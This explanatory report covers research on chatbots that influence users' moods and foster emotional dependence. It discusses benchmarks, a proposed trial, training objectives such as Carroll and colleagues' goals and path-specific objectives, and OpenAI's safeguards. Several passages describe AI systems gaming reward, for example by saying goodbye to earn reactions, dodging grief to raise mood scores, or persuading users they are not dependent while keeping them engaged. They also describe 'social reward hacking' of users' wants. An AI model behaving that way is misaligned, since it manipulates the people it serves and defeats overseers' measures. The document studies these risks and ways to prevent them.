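The top three models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Even the best models were relatively weak at helping users manage emotions and at challenging them at the right moment. Models built for role-play scored near the bottom. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how a good friend or a counsellor would score.

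GPT-4o's result shows how much a chatbot's ranking depends on the measure. In Tan and colleagues' test, it kept users in a better mood than Qwen3-235B did, but here it scored almost two points lower than Qwen3-235B. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and it had an unusual advantage in the mood test because it also played the user. Still, a chatbot that cheers people up may not support them well.

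Simulated users are a weakness of both tests. Liu and colleagues trained their simulator on real users' messages, which made it more lifelike. But only 2.28% of those messages revealed something deeply personal in response to good support, so the team added artificial examples. The simulator's reaction to excellent support therefore comes largely from the designers' theory of how people open up.

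Researchers will probably rely more on simulations because real conversations are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon team is exploring simulations, along with court documents from cases of alleged harm, to study how unhealthy attachments develop. A simulation can't show a user neglecting friends unless researchers include those friends in it. Before relying on a simulation to study attachment, researchers should check that it reproduces what real users did over the same number of weeks.

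### A proposed field test of settling

None of these measures directly tests whether an adaptive system holds people in a stable emotional state. The following design could, but it is inferred from the theory and from gaps in existing trials, not taken from a published protocol.

1. For two weeks before the trial, participants report their mood at random moments every day. They also say how they would like their feelings to change, and what they would want to change them.
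2. Researchers then randomly assign them to three groups for three months. One group gets a chatbot that adapts its tone to the user's mood. Another gets the same chatbot, but its tone follows a different user's mood, like the comparison suggested for PAIR. The third group gets no chatbot.
3. Everyone keeps reporting their mood daily, including people who stop using the chatbot.
4. After three months, a random half of each chatbot group loses access. Researchers follow everybody for another two months.

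The analysis compares the groups' average mood, how much mood varies between users, and how quickly it returns to baseline. Daily reports would miss feelings that fade within minutes, so participants should also answer more frequent prompts on a few days each month.

If the hypothesis is right, the adaptive group should differ from the mismatched group as the worked example predicts, with moods that converge, split or take longer to recover. The difference should fade in people who lose access. The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be if the two groups stayed closely matched on all three measures. With 1,000 people in each group and a roughly bell-shaped distribution of mood scores, the trial would usually detect a 9% difference in spread or a difference in average mood of an eighth of a standard deviation. A null result would therefore make effects larger than these unlikely,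 at least over three months.

Other results would count against parts of the hypothesis. If both chatbot groups differed from the group without a chatbot but not from each other, chatbots would affect mood, but not by adapting to emotion. If everyone's mood rose by the same amount, users' moods would not be converging, though the chatbot could still be holding each user's mood at a new level. If the mood of people who lost access stayed the same and still differed from that of the no-chatbot group, the chatbot would no longer be maintaining the difference. It might persist because their baseline had moved or because they had lost touch with friends.

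The mismatched chatbot is the design's main weakness. It may sound cheerful to someone in mourning, so a difference between the groups could come from its bad replies instead of the other chatbot's adaptation. Adding groups whose chatbots adapt less, using limits like Brandt's, would help separate these explanations, because a real effect of adaptation should grow as the chatbot adapts more. All versions would also need the same careful response to a user in crisis. The trial uses a chatbot that doesn't retrain on its users. To test retraining too, a company would have to train a separate copy on each group's conversations.

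### When a measure becomes a training target

Once researchers have a measure, developers will want to train chatbots to score well on it. Liu and colleagues suggest using some of their scores as a reward, to counter training that favours warmth over substance. This could improve chatbots, but a chatbot can also learn to raise its score without getting better. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye because doing so earned heart reactions.

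A chatbot trained to maximise average mood could change the subject whenever a widow mentioned her husband. One trained to lower users' scores for dependence could persuade them that they don't need it while they use it as much as before. Sharing one's private life was the most frequent sign of overreliance in Nguyen and colleagues' data, so a message that earns a chatbot a reward for deeper disclosure could also count as a sign of overreliance.

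Developers can partly guard against this by keeping some measures out of training and using them only as checks. Mood reported the next morning, away from the chatbot, would be a good check, since a chatbot can't improve it just by getting someone to type cheerful words. The protection weakens if a company keeps whichever version scores best on the check, which is the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues simulated.

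## Training goals and designs meant to avoid the effect

Even if developers keep some measures out of training as checks, they still have to train the system on something. Researchers have proposed goals under which a system would gain nothing by changing how its users feel, or could make only changes that users would welcome. So far they have worked these out on paper or tried them in simulations. Companies have taken the simpler approach of writing down what a good reply looks like and training the chatbot to produce it.

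### Four protective goals and one anxious user

Carroll and colleagues compared eight training goals. Four of them, real-time, final, initial and myopic reward, can leave people anxious, as the earlier feed example showed. The other four are meant to protect the user, but each can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A woman has three sessions with a chatbot and is anxious at the start of the first. In each session, the chatbot can reassure her, take her through an exercise in facing what she fears, or do nothing. Reassurance feels good at the time but leaves her anxious at the next session. The exercise is unpleasant for an anxious person but leaves her calm.

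| | Reassurance | Exercise | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating when anxious | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Her rating when calm | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Without the chatbot, she might stay anxious throughout, or a friend might help her stay calm from the second session on. In either case, a chatbot trained on real-time reward would reassure her every time, for a total of 9 points, and she would stay anxious.

**Natural-shift reward** scores each session with the ratings of the person the user would have been by then without the system:

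maximise Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) · R(x_t; θ)

Here x_t is what happens in session t, θ is a state such as anxious or calm, and R(x_t; θ) is the rating that a person in that state gives x_t. The formula weights each rating by the probability that the user would have been in that state. The penalised recommender described earlier used a similar term.

If the woman would have stayed anxious without the chatbot, only her anxious ratings count, so the chatbot reassures her three times and never offers the exercise. If she would have recovered with her friend's help, the chatbot still reassures her in the first session, which keeps her anxious into the second. It then gives her the exercise because she would have rated it at 3 if she had become calm, although she rates it at −2 while anxious. She recovers one session later than she would have without the chatbot.

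**Constrained real-time reward** uses the user's actual ratings but forbids any influence on the user's state:

maximise Σ_t R(x_t; θ_t), on condition that every sequence of states is as likely as it would be under inaction

This condition protects the woman if she would have recovered on her own. The chatbot can't reassure her in the first session, since that would delay her recovery, so it does nothing until she is calm. But if she would have stayed anxious, the chatbot can't give her the exercise in either of the first two sessions, because the exercise would make her calm when she would otherwise have been anxious. The condition forbids calming an anxious person as well as frightening a calm one. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the best policy under this goal was to do nothing.

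**Privileged reward** scores everything with the ratings of one state, θ*, that the developer has chosen as the right judge:

maximise Σ_t R(x_t; θ*)

If the developer uses only the ratings the woman gives when calm, the chatbot gives the exercise every time, and she is calm from the second session whether or not she has a helpful friend. This is a good result, but the developer has in effect chosen it. If the developer used only her anxious ratings, the chatbot would reassure her for as long as she kept coming. Using only her calm ratings also has a drawback, because the chatbot would give her the exercise even if she rated it −1,000 when anxious.

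A person's judgment when calm is also the wrong standard in some cases, such as the earlier one of the man who was right to worry about a lump on his neck. Even a system that follows a well-chosen standard can lead people to outcomes they dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds he dislikes the life.

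**ParetoUD** avoids choosing a judge. It allows a policy only if, for every state θ that the user could reach:

average Σ_t R(x_t; θ) under the policy ≥ average Σ_t R(x_t; θ) under inaction

Carroll and colleagues call this condition *unambiguous desirability*, the "UD" in the name. The policy must also be *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no other allowed policy scores higher under one state's ratings and at least as high under every other state's ratings.

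Doing nothing scores 0 by both sets of ratings. Three sessions of reassurance score 9 by the woman's anxious ratings but −3 by her calm ones, so they fail. Three exercises also fail, scoring −6 by her anxious ratings and 9 by her calm ones. Two sessions of reassurance and one exercise pass, scoring 4 and 1. No other plan improves one of these scores without lowering the other.

This looks like a sensible compromise, but it depends on how much she dreads the exercise. If she rated it −10 instead of −2 while anxious, the only plan that would pass is doing nothing, however many sessions there were. People with a severe phobia may well rate such an exercise that low, so the rule could forbid help to those who most need it.

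The rule also ignores the order of the sessions. The chatbot could calm her with the exercise first, then make her anxious again by reassuring her. The score would be the same because people in this model rate what the system does, not how it changes them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people rate changes in their own states, which would account for their meta-preferences.

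Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight goals risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Developers therefore have to accept a system that does very little or decide which influence is acceptable. Small examples can show that a particular goal fails, but they can't prove that every possible goal fails. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it. But their analysis assumes that the developer cares only about the user's welfare and already knows how the user would rate everything in every state. Real companies also have to make money and estimate those ratings.

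### Cutting the path through the user's mood

Instead of choosing whose ratings count, developers could choose which consequences of an action count. This is the idea behind Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A chatbot's reply can increase engagement in at least two ways, which a causal diagram shows as two chains of arrows:

- reply → usefulness of the answer → engagement
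- reply → user's mood → engagement

A system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Both chains meet this condition, so a system trained on engagement has an incentive to control the user's mood as well as to be useful. A *path-specific objective* cuts the arrow from the reply to the mood when it calculates the reward:

score of action a = expected reward if the system takes action a but the user's mood develops as it would have after a default action

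Suppose one reply solves the user's problem and leads to two more visits, while another frightens the user and leads to five more visits, all caused by the fear. Ordinary training for engagement favours the frightening reply. Under a path-specific objective, the frightening reply scores zero, because the score is calculated as if the user's fear were at the level that would have followed a plain default reply.

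Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call *delicate* states, which are easy to harm on purpose and hard to specify a desirable form for. Their main examples are preferences and political beliefs, but a person's mood seems to qualify too. A developer who uses the method doesn't have to decide which moods are good.

The researchers tested path-specific objectives in two simulations. In the first, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the program can push that person into a river. An ordinary program pushes the person and takes the short way, while a program with a path-specific objective takes the long way. When the researchers made the second program act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. The program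 therefore adapts to where the person is but doesn't move the person to gain points.

The second test used the simulated news site where recommenders had shifted their readers' interests. Farquhar and colleagues treated those interests as delicate, but still let the program earn readers' loyalty by recommending well. With this protection, interests drifted more slowly, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer.

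Even so, the simulated readers' interests kept drifting. The readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that picked topics at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them more, even without an incentive to, because it showed each reader the same topics repeatedly.

The anxious woman could have the same problem. Suppose she would recover if the chatbot did nothing, and doing nothing is the default action. She arrives anxious, so reassuring her earns 3 points immediately, and the calculation leaves out how reassurance affects her later mood. The chatbot reassures her, she comes back anxious, and it makes the same calculation again. She could stay anxious indefinitely, even though the chatbot isn't rewarded for keeping her that way, because it isn't penalized for it either.

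Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Momentary mood doesn't look very stable, since a single hostile post in a feed made readers angrier and sadder. A person's emotional baseline may be much harder to shift by accident.

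The method also requires an estimate of how the user's mood would have developed after the default action. Experiments alone can't supply this beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers simulate a default policy they trust, assume a rule for how the state changes naturally, or hold the state at its present value. For mood, the psychologists' equations for the return to baseline could supply the natural rule. Holding the mood constant is simplest, but it would treat a passing panic as permanent.

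Ashton and Franklin criticise path-specific objectives, as they do the penalised recommender, for ignoring whether the user wants to change. A woman who uses a chatbot to become less anxious wants it to affect her mood, but a path-specific objective does not reward the chatbot for doing so.

### Asking people later, or asking what they would want on reflection

Developers could instead wait before asking users how satisfied they are. A user might enjoy a flattering reply on Monday but regret taking its advice by Friday, and a rating given then would reflect that regret. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, however, this is close to final reward, because only the user's later judgement counts.

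After three exercises the anxious woman is calm, and looking back, she gives them 9 points. She also gives 9 points to three sessions of reassurance, though she is still anxious after them. A developer who surveyed her afterwards could not tell from her score whether the chatbot had helped her recover or kept her anxious.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more in the long run than nagging her about her diet, so it soothes her. She goes back to fast food and ends up truly satisfied. Waiting longer to measure her satisfaction would not reveal a problem, even though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

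Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that researchers should evaluate a chatbot within its relationship with its user. They define *socioaffective alignment* as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. They call its failure *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues to shape what the user wants and perceives, earning short-term rewards such as longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. They worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intends, because these are hard to notice.

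The paper bases its idea of well-being on three psychological needs and describes a dilemma for each:

- **Competence**, the sense of mastering things. A chatbot can meet a user's immediate wants, or it can accept some discomfort now for the sake of growth later.
- **Autonomy**, the ability to make choices that are one's own. A chatbot can help people decide, but the same help can shape what they want.
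- **Relatedness**, the sense of belonging. A chatbot can relieve loneliness, but its company may leave people less able to handle disagreement and compromise with others.

For the first dilemma, Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", which means making the chatbot's help a little harder to get so that people don't lose their own abilities. They also want developers to build tools that warn users about relationship patterns they would not endorse if they were aware of them.

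The paper proposes these ideas but doesn't test them. It also doesn't specify how much present discomfort a future benefit justifies, which a developer would need to know to turn the idea into a reward. The idea's main practical advantage over a delayed rating is that it gives researchers more to measure. If the anxious woman were equally satisfied after reassurance and after the exercises, researchers could still check whether she now handled her fears better on her own.

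OpenAI has adopted a related idea as company policy. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model affects and following relevant social and professional norms.

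In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval, and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to new information or a chance to reflect. For example, it can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

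In Carroll and colleagues' terms, OpenAI is declining to choose a privileged state. Under its policy, the chatbot would probably tell the anxious woman that reassurance tends to wear off and offer her the exercise. If she still wanted reassurance every evening, the chatbot would probably give it. This respects her choice, but it relies on her being able to reflect while she is anxious, when reflection is hardest.

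Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed "love humanity" and kindness when it deleted much of its guidance on style. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Neither approach guarantees how a chatbot will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

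### What OpenAI changed and measured

OpenAI has tried to discourage emotional dependence on ChatGPT. On October 3, 2025, it updated the chatbot's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. The company also wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from "emotional reliance", such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

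OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three comparisons of how often replies to emotionally reliant users fell short of the guide or clinicians' standards.

| Who or what judged the replies | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | about 80% |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult test conversations | the previous GPT-5 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |
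| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians, who compared the updated model with GPT-4o, found the smallest improvement, although they arguably should have found the largest. OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that the first GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. If so, the updated model should have improved more on GPT-4o than on the first GPT-5. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations. But the automated grader also scores replies against the same guide that OpenAI uses to train the model, so it could miss faults that the guide doesn't mention. The clinicians didn't always agree with one another, reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies across all the sensitive topics.

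All three comparisons are based on judgments of replies, so they can't show whether users became less dependent. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of active users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, but it gives no such figure from before the update. A fall in this percentage would be more relevant to dependence than a fall in undesired replies, though it could also happen because attached users left for a companion app where attachment was welcome.

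In an example of a good reply from OpenAI's guide, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot answers that it is glad they enjoy the conversations, but that it is there to add to the good things people give them and can't replace those people. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question may help the user understand their preference, but it also invites another message. A user could spend an hour talking to ChatGPT about seeing more of their friends, and every reply could comply with the guide.

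OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. This is a change from April 2025, when none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. But these tests score replies, and dependence develops over weeks. The company reports over 95% reliability in long conversations, but this figure is for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI says these cover self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out emotional reliance.

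As another safeguard, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would send some conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, because such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The switch could make a dangerous reply less likely, but it could also change the chatbot's manner when a user is most upset, and sudden changes of manner have distressed attached users before. The company's October figures don't separate the effect of the switch from that of the new training.

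### Breaks, referrals and limits on memory

Some designs change how people use the product without changing the training goal. Researchers have tested several of these designs on people or have evidence about similar ones, but companies have deployed others without publishing findings on how they affect users' emotions.

| Design | How far it has got | Closest evidence about users |
|---|---|---|
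| Feeds with fewer hostile or extreme posts | tested on people | less anger and sadness while reading, but no effect on well-being in a six-month trial of less divisive feeds |
| Feeds ranked by what users say they want | simulated from real people's ratings | more pleasant reactions to single posts |
| Reminders to take a break | deployed in ChatGPT | people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than people who gave it up for a day |
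| Encouragement to talk to other people | deployed in ChatGPT | OpenAI's scores for replies, with no measure of users' contact with others |
| Limits on memory in emotional conversations | proposed | access to earlier conversations did not affect well-being in a month-long trial |
| A notice when a conversation turns emotional | proposed | labels predicting a web page's effect on mood changed which pages people chose |

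OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. According to Ubergizmo (2025), the company said it doesn't aim to maximise time spent on ChatGPT and wants people to get something done and return to their lives. A reminder is far weaker than two weeks without AI, and many users may dismiss it. OpenAI's October report mentions the reminders but gives no figures on whether people took breaks, or how they felt if they did.

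Shi and colleagues propose regularly prompting users to share a worry with a friend, a relative or a professional. This could restore contact that the chatbot had displaced. But if someone has nobody to call, the prompt might only remind them that they are lonely. Helping a user prepare for a conversation may work better than telling them to have one, since people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation were more likely to later have it.

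The proposed limit on memory has weaker support. Shi and colleagues argue that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations makes it feel familiar and speeds up attachment. But access to earlier conversations made little difference in the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots. A limit might matter more after a year, or for delusions that the chatbot's own earlier messages help sustain.

A notice that a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support would at least reach people who hadn't planned to confide in a chatbot. Shi and colleagues also propose that companies warn new users that the chatbot may change whom they turn to for support. They acknowledge that such notices would raise awareness without removing the risk. The same was true of warnings in the simulations of sycophantic chatbots.

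Developers could also limit how readily a chatbot validates users' beliefs. Results from the number-rule task suggest that this could help people reason. But neither that task nor the trials of sycophantic chatbots can show how a more neutral reply would affect the mood of someone in distress, who might find it cold.

Shi and colleagues also call for regulation. California's Senate Bill 243, from October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to make certain disclosures and protect vulnerable users. Shi and colleagues argue that such laws should clearly cover general assistants too, and address how people's habits change over months as well as what happens in a single conversation. They would require large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact and more loneliness. Like the surveys of chatbot users, such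 an audit could find a link without showing that the chatbot caused it.

One ambitious proposal is to stop companies from rewarding a chatbot for time spent, messages sent or return visits in emotional support conversations. This would remove a direct incentive to keep unhappy people talking. To be effective, the rule would also have to cover how companies choose between versions of the chatbot, since releasing the one that brings the most people back could still select for dependence.
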